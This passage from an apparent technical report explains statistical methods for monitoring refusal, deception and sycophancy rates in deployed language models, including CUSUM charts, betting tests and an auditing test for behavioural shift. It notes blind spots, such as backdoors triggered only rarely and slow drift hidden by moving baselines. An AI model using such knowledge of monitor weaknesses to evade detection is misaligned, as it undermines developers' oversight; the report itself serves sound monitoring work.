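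*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) illustrates how differences between requests add variation. The study counted the brands that language models recommended in each answer. If recommendations were independent random events, the variance of this count would be about equal to its mean. The variance was 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean among repeated answers to one question, but 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean across different questions. The data cover only brand recommendations, and the list of tracked brands limited the counts, so the figures themselves do not apply to refusals.

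One of two common remedies is the *Rao–Scott correction*, which survey statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed in the 1980s. Its simplest form divides $X^2$ by the design effect. This reduces the example's statistic from 9.05 to 3.12, below the threshold of 3.84. With more than two categories, it divides by an average design effect.

The other remedy is *resampling by user*. A program draws users at random from the data, with replacement, until it has the original number. It keeps all the responses to each user it draws, recalculates the difference in refusal rates and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error, and it allows for heavy users. Żatuchin recommends a similar method for repeated questions to a model.

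Resampling also helps when the same people use both versions. The figure of 2.9 is for two periods with different users. If the users are the same and each person's habits are steady, a novelist who raises the refusal count in the first week also raises it in the second, and much of the extra variation cancels out of the difference. The program must keep each user's responses from both weeks together when it resamples to account for this.

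Both remedies require more than the total counts, which creates a small conflict with privacy. A provider that does not want to store a count for every user can randomly assign each user to one of 100 groups and store only the group totals. All of a user's responses fall into the same group, so the variation between groups reflects the clustering. The software still needs an identifier for each user while it counts, but can discard the identifiers afterwards.

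### Measuring a change across all categories

A provider may also want a single number for how far the whole distribution has moved. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_j |P_j-q_j|$$

The total variation distance is the smallest fraction of responses that would have to switch category to turn the old distribution into the new one. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend its complement, the overlap between the two distributions, because it is easy to explain to people without statistical training.

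The *Jensen–Shannon distance* compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m_j = (P_j+q_j)/2$. In the form used in Microsoft's ProxyDrift, it is

$$\text{JSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_j\left(P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{m_j}+q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}\right)}.$$

Levit and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon distance over total variation because it reacts strongly when a category appears in only one distribution. For example, if one of two categories falls from 50% to 47%, or from 3% to zero, the total variation is 0.03 in both cases. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.025 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

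The population stability index (PSI) also gives extra weight to relative changes in small categories. The table shows the PSI for a model whose refusals double from 2% to 4% of responses, along with the total variation and the value of $X^2$ for 100,000 responses in each period.

| Output category | Before | After | Part of total variation | Part of PSI | Part of $X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
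| Answer | 90% | 87% | 0.015 | 0.0010 | 51 |
| Tool call | 5% | 6% | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 91 |
| Refusal | 2% | 4% | 0.010 | 0.0139 | 667 |
| Other | 3% | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 808 |

Refusals account for most of the PSI, but the total is about 0.017, far below the usual alarm level of 0.1. With only two categories, refusals and everything else, refusals would have to rise from 2% to about 8.6% for the PSI to reach 0.1. The chi-squared statistic, however, is 808, about 100 times its threshold of 7.81, so the frequencies have clearly changed.

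The usual PSI thresholds have little statistical basis. Potgieter and colleagues trace them to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who named the index and gave the thresholds in an example without stating a hypothesis to test. Du Pisanie and Visagie instead cite a 2006 textbook by Siddiqi for the same rule. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the thresholds without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes. The upper threshold is usually 0.25, but *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets it at 0.2.

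Because the thresholds ignore sample size, a small sample can cross them by chance when nothing has changed. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers from an unchanged population with ten equal risk groups, and the index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie also used ten equal groups, but with samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 customers. They simulated a million samples of each size with no underlying change, and the index never reached 0.1.

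A provider can instead calculate what PSI to expect by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) report in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* that, if nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$. With four categories and 100,000 responses per period, it should exceed 0.00016 only 5% of the time. The customary alarm level of 0.1 would match a 5% test only with about 156 responses per period.

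The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity under the square root before division by $\ln 2$, follows the same distribution divided by eight. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with 200 observations per period, a test based on this divergence gave fewer false alarms than one based on PSI, but it detected a real change only 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the PSI test. They recommend at least 400 observations per period for these approximations, which a small segment of traffic may not have.

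Distances and chi-squared tests also depend on how finely the provider divides the categories. In an example by du Pisanie and Visagie, the shares of customers in ten groups change from 10% each to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on. The PSI is 0.275, enough to reject the scorecard. If the bank had merged neighbouring pairs to make five groups, each would still hold 20% and the PSI would be zero. Similarly, if a provider counted polite and curt refusals together, a model that switched from one to the other would appear unchanged.

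### Rare categories

The most serious failures are usually rare, and rare events require a great deal of traffic. The number of responses needed from each version to detect a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from a *power* of 80%, meaning the test would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, a provider needs about 235,000 responses per version, which would contain about 24 cases before the change and 47 after it. At 100,000 responses a day, collecting them takes between two and three days per version, or about a week with a design effect of 2.9.

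Classifier errors raise the number of responses needed much further. In the earlier deception example, the observed rate rose only from 0.109% to 0.118% when deception doubled. Detecting that change with the same power takes about 2.2 million responses per version, nine times as many as with a perfect grader. Most of the extra responses are needed to distinguish the additional deceptive responses from random variation in the number of false positives.

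The z-test and the chi-squared test are also unreliable when counts are very small. Karasan and Hekimoğlu give the usual rule that each category should have an expected count of at least five, or ten to be safer. Below that, a provider can use an exact test. If two versions handle equal traffic and have the same failure rate, each failure is equally likely to come from either version. Two failures from the old version and eight from the new one then give a p-value of 0.11, so this fourfold rise is not significant at the 5% level. If the old version had no failures, the new one would need at least six for the difference to be significant.

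Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that sets the alarm level for a distance over many categories. A program draws many samples from the old shares, each the same size as the new sample, and calculates the distance for each. The alarm level is the value that only 5% of these distances exceed. This method treats the old shares as exactly known, which is reasonable if the baseline is much larger than the new sample. When the two versions have similar traffic, the program should simulate both samples.

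A count of zero does not rule out a low failure rate. If a failure does not occur in 100,000 independent responses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, the upper limit of a 95% interval. A provider that needs to rule out much lower rates has to collect more traffic or use targeted tests.

### Testing many categories at once

OpenAI tracks 20 categories of undesired behaviour. A provider that tests 20 categories at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. Testing each category separately for every combination of ten languages and five products takes 1,000 tests and produces about 50 false alarms on average. Repeating the tests every day produces more.

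The simplest solution is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 categories the level becomes 0.0025. The p-value in the refusal example is 0.0026 before any allowance for clustering, so the result is narrowly non-significant. With 1,000 tests the level is 0.00005, and $z$ must exceed about 4.1. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses more real changes.

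If the provider is willing to investigate a few false alarms, it can use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. A program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/20$, the second with $2 \times 0.05/20$ and so on. It finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flags that category and all those before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0026 and 0.006 and the rest are above 0.05, it flags three categories, whereas Bonferroni flags only one. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation, so it may not hold exactly when putting a response in one category keeps it out of the others.

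Another option is a single chi-squared test of the whole distribution, but it can miss a change in just one category. With 20 categories, $X^2$ averages 19 by chance alone and must exceed 30.1 to be significant, so random variation in the other categories can hide a moderate increase in deception. A provider especially concerned about deception should plan a separate test for it before looking at the counts.

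If each response belongs to exactly one category, the shares add up to 100%, so one cannot rise unless another falls. Suppose a model gives 90,000 answers, 5,000 tool calls, 2,000 refusals and 3,000 other responses in a day. The next day, an automated script sends 10,000 extra requests, and the model refuses them all. The share of answers drops from 90% to 82% and the share of tool calls from 5% to 4.5%. Separate tests would flag both drops, even though the model gave the same number of answers and made the same number of tool calls as the day before.

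The provider can detect this from the ratios between categories. The model still gives 18 answers for every tool call, as it did before the script. If it had begun to refuse questions it used to answer, the ratio would have fallen. The provider should therefore keep the raw counts as well as the percentages. Overlapping yes-or-no categories do not have this constraint, but the provider must test them separately, because the multi-category chi-squared test assumes that each response appears only once.

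### Ordinary variation as the yardstick

Even with a correction for clustering, a test can produce a significant result because of normal changes in use rather than a change in the model. Exams, holidays and news events affect many people at once, so refusal rates vary from week to week by more than we would expect from the number of users. It is more realistic to compare a change in the rate with how much the rate usually varies while the model version stays the same. OpenAI has also found variation within a single deployment.

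Suppose that in the eight weeks before the new version, the old one had refusal rates of 2.00%, 2.06%, 1.99%, 2.03%, 1.95%, 2.01%, 2.07% and 2.00%. The typical (root-mean-square) change from one week to the next is 0.064 percentage points, about three times the standard error of 0.020 in the original z-test. Six of the seven changes were at least as large as the rise to 2.06% in the new version's first week, so that rise is unremarkable. With only eight weeks of history, a change would have to reach roughly 0.15 points to be significant at the 5% level.

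This comparison needs no data on individual users, because the weekly rates already include the effects of clustering, but it does need many weeks of data. If the new version has no effect, its first weekly change still has about a one-in-eight chance of being the largest of the eight, so that result would not be strong evidence. To reduce the chance to one in 20, the provider needs 19 earlier changes, or 20 weeks of data. GPT-4o received five major updates in a year, an average of about ten weeks apart. The provider can combine the changes within several earlier versions, leaving out the weeks in which it switched. It can also use daily rates if it compares the same days of the week, because people ask for different things at weekends.

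The baseline also has to exclude periods with known faults. If it included the weeks in August and September 2025 when bugs degraded Claude's responses, the usual variation would look larger than it was, and later problems would be harder to detect. The provider should decide which weeks to exclude before it sees the new version's results. Otherwise, it could choose exclusions that make almost any change look significant. Even a clean baseline covers only the kinds of variation that occurred during it. If a release coincides with the start of the school year, requests may change more than they did in any earlier week, and the resulting shift in refusals would look like an effect of the new version.

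## Monitoring continuously without too many false alarms

A 5% significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for one comparison planned in advance. If a provider tests its counts every day, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level have a $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%, chance of giving at least one false alarm.

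Testing a growing total each day also risks false alarms. The risk rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it never stops rising. Lindon and Malek (2020) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that anyone who keeps collecting data until an ordinary test is significant is certain to succeed eventually, even if there is no effect. In their simulations without any real change, a repeated chi-squared test gave 654 false alarms, while a test designed for repeated testing gave 37.

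*Who Drifted* measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in AI monitoring. An AI grader repeatedly rescored answers that people had already rated, and a z-test checked its recent scores each time a new one arrived. The study calls this the industry's default practice. When the grader never changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of runs with chatbot answers and 67% of runs with summaries.

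If the provider knows how many times it will look, it can divide the 5% among the looks. This is called a *group sequential test*. Spotify uses these tests for its experiments, according to its article *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. The method suits a two-week trial of a new version, but the provider cannot extend the trial after the last planned look without losing the guarantee. Monitoring a deployed model has no planned end, so it needs a different method.

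### The cumulative sum chart

The *cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart* adds up evidence from day to day, so several slightly high counts can together raise an alarm. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on quality control. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the Page–Hinkley test.

The provider first chooses the daily count it expects, $\lambda_0$, and a higher count that it wants to detect quickly, $\lambda_1$. Each day's count $y_t$ earns a score $s_t$, which the provider adds to a running total $C_t$:

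$$s_t = y_t \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0), \qquad C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}+s_t)$$

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the count would be if the true average were $\lambda_1$ rather than $\lambda_0$. It assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The provider resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $h$.

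Suppose a provider expects 100 refusals a day, tunes the chart to 130 and sets the threshold at 5. A day with 130 refusals adds about 4.1. The table shows five other days.

| Day | Refusals | Score for the day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 97 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 118 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wednesday | 124 | +2.5 | 3.5 |
| Thursday | 109 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| Friday | 127 | +3.3 | 5.4 (alarm) |

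A day counts as evidence of a rise only if it has more than $(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)/\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)$ refusals, which is about 114 here. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* calls this the reference value. A day with 110 refusals subtracts about 1.1 from the total. After a lasting 10% rise, the total therefore tends to fall, and the chart raises an alarm only if enough unusually high days occur close together.

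How long this takes depends on the threshold. The next table gives approximate average waits, based on a formula by the statistician David Siegmund. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same formula to design similar charts for mobile networks.

| Chart | Wait for a false alarm | Wait after a rise to 110 | Wait after a rise to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 130, threshold 5 | 2.3 years | 23 days | 1.8 days |
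| Tuned to 130, threshold 10 | 340 years | 130 days | 3.0 days |
| Tuned to 110, threshold 5 | 2.6 years | 11 days | 2.5 days |
| Tuned to 110, threshold 10 | 390 years | 21 days | 4.6 days |

One false alarm about every two years may be acceptable for a single chart. But with a chart for each of the 1,000 combinations of category, language and product in the earlier example, a threshold of 5 would produce about one false alarm a day. Raising the threshold to 10 reduces this to about one every four months. The charts tuned to 130 would still detect a 30% rise in three days, but they would usually take months to detect a 10% rise. Tuning them to 110 shortens that wait to three weeks but slightly slows the detection of large rises. A provider can also run both kinds of chart, but this produces more false alarms.

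These waits are too optimistic if refusals cluster by user. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, the first chart gives a false alarm about once a month instead of every 2.3 years. The provider should therefore set the threshold using the variation in its own past counts. A veterinary monitoring project described in *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* chose its settings to give one expected false alarm every 52 weeks.

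When a category is very rare, most daily counts are zero, so charting the number of responses between one event and the next is more informative. *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) provides tables of settings for such charts. The tables also work for category rates up to about 0.5%.

### E-values and betting

A CUSUM chart controls the average time between false alarms. A provider releasing a new version may want a stronger guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm about that version. This is possible with an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if nothing has changed.

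The usual explanation uses a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the model has changed. If the model has not changed, the bets are fair or worse, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches \$20 is therefore at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching \$20 would end up with more than a dollar on average, which these bets do not allow. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds however often the provider checks.

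The CUSUM scores provide one such bet. Each day multiplies the gambler's wealth by $e$ raised to the power of that day's score. With the chart tuned to 130, a day with 130 refusals multiplies the wealth by about 61, a day with 110 by 0.32 and a day with 100 by 0.023. If the true average is still 100, the expected factor is 1, because the rare large gains exactly balance the frequent losses.

This bet works well if the change happens on the day the betting starts. After two ordinary weeks, however, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need about 13 days with 130 refusals to get back to one dollar. E-detectors, introduced in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), solve this by starting a new one-dollar bet every day and combining the results. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes two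 ways to combine them. The provider can add up the wealth from all the bets or take the largest, and taking the largest is essentially what a CUSUM chart does.

An e-detector has a weaker guarantee than a single bet. An alarm level of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before a false alarm, but a false alarm will probably occur eventually if monitoring continues indefinitely. The guarantee is also conservative. A CUSUM threshold of 5 corresponds to wealth of $e^5$, or about 148, which guarantees an average wait of at least 148 days, whereas the estimate in the table was 2.3 years.

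Betting also makes it easier to look for changes of unknown size. The gambler can split each dollar among bets tuned to 110, 130 and 200 refusals, because a mixture of fair bets is still fair. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) recommends such mixtures. If the split is equal, the best bet has to earn three times as much to reach the same alarm level, which usually adds only a little delay.

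The gambler can change strategy each day, as long as each bet is placed before the new data arrive. Zhou and colleagues had a program learn from past text or images what kind of change to bet on next. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI system that writes doctors' notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. They could also detect changes for which nobody had defined a category. But the program has to examine the content, so a provider that keeps only category counts cannot use it.

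### A betting test for category counts

Lindon and Malek's test applies the idea to any number of categories. The provider specifies a baseline share $\theta_i$ for each category. Before each response, the test predicts the category shares from the responses so far. When response number $n$ falls into category $i$, the test multiplies its running score by

$$\frac{(\alpha_i + S_i)\,/\,(\sum_j \alpha_j + n - 1)}{\theta_i},$$

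where $S_i$ is the number of earlier responses in that category. The $\alpha$ values are starting counts that the provider chooses. They keep the first predictions from being extreme, and larger values close to the baseline proportions make the test more sensitive to small changes.

Suppose the baseline refusal rate is 2% and the test now predicts 4%. A refusal doubles the score, and any other response multiplies it by $0.96/0.98$. If the true rate is still 2%, the expected factor is $0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times (0.96/0.98) = 1$. The final score does not depend on the order of the responses, so the provider can calculate it from the category totals. In one of Lindon and Malek's simulations, the baseline shares were 10%, 40% and 50% and the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%. The score passed 20 after 144 observations.

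The guarantee assumes independent responses and an exactly known baseline. With a million responses a day, the test would eventually detect a trivial error in the baseline, or ordinary variation between weekdays. Lindon and Malek encountered this problem with sign-ups to a streaming service. They first assumed constant sign-up rates, but the results were so inconsistent that the assumption had to be wrong.

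One solution was to run two versions at the same time and compare only the successful sign-ups. If the new version receives 20% of the traffic and performs the same as the old one, each sign-up has a 20% chance of coming from it, however busy the day is. This requires any change over time to multiply both versions' sign-up rates by the same factor. The same approach works for refusals. In another test at a streaming company, it took less than a second to expose a fault that affected about 60% of devices, because the new version was starting too few videos. Clustering by user remains a problem, though *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops tests that allow repeated looks at clustered data.

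*Who Drifted* compared a betting test with a Page–Hinkley test on the same grader scores. The Page–Hinkley threshold was set using 60 separate runs without a change, and both methods gave false alarms in fewer than 10% of runs. When a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the grader, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs with chatbot answers and 83% of runs with summaries, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. Both detected a large simulated change in nearly every run. The betting test was therefore better at detecting small changes, though a differently tuned Page–Hinkley test might have narrowed the gap.

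### The behavioural shift auditing test

A test that can detect any change, however small, will raise alarms about changes that nobody minds. To avoid this, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) added a tolerance to a betting test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The test is meant for developers checking that further training has not altered unrelated behaviour, and for regulators checking through an API that a model still behaves like the version they certified.

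The test sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one. A scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, $\phi$, learns from earlier batches of scores how to tell the two models apart, and then bets on the next batch. For each prompt, the wealth changes by the factor

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $b$ is the original model's score, $b'$ is the current model's score and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the factor is always positive. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20.

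If the two models have the same distribution of scores, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ are equal on average, so the bet has no expected gain. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected value of the numerator is at most $1+\varepsilon$. Because $1+\varepsilon$ never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, the bet still has no expected gain and the 5% limit holds.

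The distance is easier to interpret for a yes-or-no category. If a refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the distance is at most the difference between the two refusal rates. If the network can use almost its full range, the distance nearly equals that difference, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a change of about one percentage point.

Richter and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. They then tested these versions for changes in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. With up to 2,000 prompts and 48 repetitions, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for those that had changed more.

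When each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts. An ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, was repeated after every batch of 25 prompts and gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models and none for the third. The betting test gave false alarms in 4.2% of runs for one model and none for the other two. With only 24 runs per model, the difference is four false alarms against one, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is better evidence for it than this comparison.

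The team then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic on average. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The test tolerated a distance of up to 0.0038 from the original, which is the distance produced by changing only the random sampling settings. With this tolerance, it detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original.

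In the translation study, the tolerance was about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with a few worked examples in the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that scored 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 0.168 for Llama 3. It detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 prompts.

A repeat with larger models shows how much the result depends on the tolerance. Worked examples improved the larger Llama 3 far more, so the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604, about eight times as wide as before. The larger Aya model scored 0.123 and Llama 3 with the simple prompt scored 0.079, but the test detected no change beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The estimated distance also kept growing as the network received more training data, so a tolerance based on a small sample may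 not mean the same thing in a longer test.

These studies needed few prompts because the changes they tested affected scores across many responses. If deception rises from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, a run of 2,000 prompts will usually contain no cases, either before or after the rise. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. The test also needs a reliable scoring program, which they say is still an open problem for deception. Because both models must answer the same prompts, the test cannot run directly on counts from live traffic.

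### Choosing a baseline

All these methods compare new data with a baseline, and even a small error in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If a provider estimates the expected count from eight days of data, the estimate will typically be off by about 3.5%. If the baseline is set at 100 refusals when the true average is 103.5, the first CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about every 200 days instead of every 2.3 years.

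A single average is also misleading if use follows a weekly pattern. Suppose a provider normally sees 110 refusals on each weekday and 75 on each weekend day, which averages 100. A 30% rise on a Saturday brings the count to 98, which looks ordinary on a chart with a baseline of 100. With a separate baseline for Saturdays, the same count adds 3.2 to the score. The expected count should also scale with traffic, since twice as many requests will normally produce twice as many refusals. Hospitals make a similar adjustment for individual patients. The charts in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* compare each patient's death or survival with their predicted risk.

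Seasonal patterns are harder to learn, because one complete cycle takes a year and few model versions stay in use that long. A moving baseline adapts to the season without a full year of data. *FluBreaks*, a study of flu outbreaks, used the previous seven weeks as its baseline and left a one-week gap before the current week. The gap reduces the chance that the start of an outbreak will raise the baseline used to detect it.

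A moving baseline also adapts to slow drift in the model, so it can miss it. Comparing each version only with the one before has the same problem. Suppose a provider ignores rises of less than 15%, and seven versions in a row each refuse 10% more often than the last. No comparison raises an alarm, but the refusal rate nearly doubles, from 2.0% to 3.9%. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives formulas for comparing with the previous period and with the original baseline. A provider needs both comparisons, because the first helps identify which release caused a sudden change and the second reveals gradual change.

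The fixed baseline also needs its own limit. For example, the provider could investigate whenever the refusal rate passes 3%, regardless of the size of the latest change. The baseline will become less relevant as people find new uses for the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or face changing inputs. If the provider replaces the baseline, it should keep the old one and record the total change up to that point. Otherwise, each replacement resets the measured drift to zero.

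## Separating a changed model from changed users in observed counts

A provider that has confirmed a change in a category rate still has to work out whether the model or its users changed. If it has counts by segment, it can use arithmetic to split the change into a model effect and a mix effect. The two parts always add up to the total change, but they separate the model's contribution from the users' only under assumptions that often fail in real traffic.

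### Splitting the change in two

The overall category rate is an average of the rates in the segments, weighted by traffic:

$$R = \sum_s w_s\, r_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of all responses that fall in segment $s$, and $r_s$ is the category rate within that segment. Suppose refusal rates fall from 1% to 0.8% in coding and from 5% to 4% in personal advice, while traffic moves from 80% coding and 20% advice to 50% each. The overall refusal rate rises by a third, from $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.8\%$ to $0.5 \times 0.8\% + 0.5 \times 4\% = 2.4\%$, even though the model refuses a fifth less often in both segments.

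The rate moves one way in every group and the other way in the total, a reversal statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. It happens here because the model refuses requests for personal advice five times as often as coding requests, and personal advice now makes up much more of the traffic.

To find out how much each change contributed, the provider can apply them one at a time. With the new refusal rates and the old traffic, the overall rate would have been 1.44%. In that order, the model lowers the rate by 0.36 percentage points and the traffic then raises it by 0.96. In the opposite order, the traffic raises the rate by 1.20 points and the model then lowers it by 0.60. Neither order is more correct, so the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed in 1955 what amounts to taking the average of the two. With a prime marking the new values, the result is

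$$R'-R = \underbrace{\sum_s \frac{w_s+w'_s}{2}\,(r'_s-r_s)}_{\text{model effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \frac{r_s+r'_s}{2}\,(w'_s-w_s)}_{\text{mix effect}}.$$

| Segment | Share of traffic | Refusal rate | Model effect (points) | Mix effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% → 50% | 1% → 0.8% | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Personal advice | 20% → 50% | 5% → 4% | −0.35 | +1.35 |
| Total | 100% | 1.8% → 2.4% | −0.48 | +1.08 |

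In the mix column, only the total has a clear meaning, because one segment's share cannot rise unless another's falls.

The symmetric split suits a single comparison between two periods. For a chart covering many versions, it is simpler to choose one reference traffic mix and recalculate every period's rate as if traffic had always had that mix. With the old mix as the reference, the chart would show refusals falling from 1.80% to 1.44%. The unadjusted rate of 2.4% is still useful for knowing how often users are refused.

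With 100,000 independent responses in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the model effect runs from −0.62 to −0.34 points. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, the interval widens to between −0.72 and −0.24. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the 20,000 old responses about personal advice, so dividing traffic into many small segments can greatly reduce precision. If a segment is empty in one period, the split cannot be calculated, because that segment has no rate for that period.

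### Segments that hide differences

The model effect is correct only if the requests within each segment are alike in both periods. Suppose personal advice consists of everyday questions, which the model refuses 2% of the time, and medical questions, which it refuses 10% of the time. If the medical share of personal advice falls from 37.5% to 25%, the segment's refusal rate falls from 5% to 4% without any change in the model. Then 0.35 of the 0.48 points attributed to the model in the table would be due to the change in the mix of requests.

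Sycophancy rates can differ widely between topics. In an Anthropic study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If the share of these conversations that were about relationships rose by ten percentage points, replacing conversations on topics with a 5% rate, the overall rate would rise from 9% to 11% even if the model had not changed.

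Requests can also change while the topic stays the same. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much real requests change. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared sets of 1,000 opening messages from English conversations using MAUVE, a similarity score that is near 1 when two sets of texts resemble each other and near 0 when they barely overlap.

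| Sets of requests compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random sets from the whole collection | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

The user groups differed in how early people had started using the service and how many requests they sent per day. Periods further apart in time were less similar. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of requests from different periods and found that the later ones tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format. Heavy users often reused templates. The requests in a segment labelled "coding" could change in these ways while its label and share of traffic stayed the same. The score for places may exaggerate the difference, since the English filter seems to have let some other languages through; one of the study's examples from Paris is in French.

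The study also trained small models on one set of requests and tested them on another. GPT-4o judged them against models trained on requests like those in the test. Models trained only on earlier requests lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, while models trained on a different user group lost 87% and won 2%. The gap is probably smaller for the models trained on earlier requests because the models they were compared with had also been trained on those requests. In either case, a model's performance can fall because its users have changed. The 73% "average loss" in the study's abstract is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in quality.

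Differences between users can affect the counts even within the same task. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country. If many new users joined, the success rate could therefore fall within every task, and a provider that segmented only by task would conclude that the model had become worse.

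Dividing the segments further, for example by language, request length or time since sign-up, can test whether they are narrow enough. If the model effect stays near −0.48 points, the original segments probably accounted for those differences, though other differences within segments may remain.

A more demanding test compares two periods in which neither the model nor the software around it changed. The true model effect is then zero, so any effect the calculation reports, beyond chance, comes from differences that the segments miss. A provider can run this test every week by comparing weekdays with the weekend. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of the index that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in its chat and Cowork products. If the model refused 4% of personal requests and 0.8% of all others, this shift alone would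 raise the overall refusal rate from 1.9% to almost 2.4% at weekends. With good segments, the calculation would attribute nearly all of the rise to the change in mix. If it instead attributes 0.3 points to the unchanged model, the provider should not take a model effect of 0.3 points seriously after a release.

### Labels that depend on the response

Segment labels must describe a request as it stood before the model replied. If the response can influence the label, part of the model effect is counted as a mix effect.

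Suppose a provider counts short and long conversations separately, and a refusal usually ends the conversation. Of 100 conversations, 40 are short, including 10 refusals, and the 60 long ones contain no refusals. A new version receives the same requests and refuses 10 more of them, which turns 10 long conversations into short ones. There are now 20 refusals among 50 short conversations. The refusal rate has doubled from 10% to 20% entirely because of the model, but the calculation attributes only 6.75 of the 10 points to the model and the other 3.25 to the changed mix of short and long conversations.

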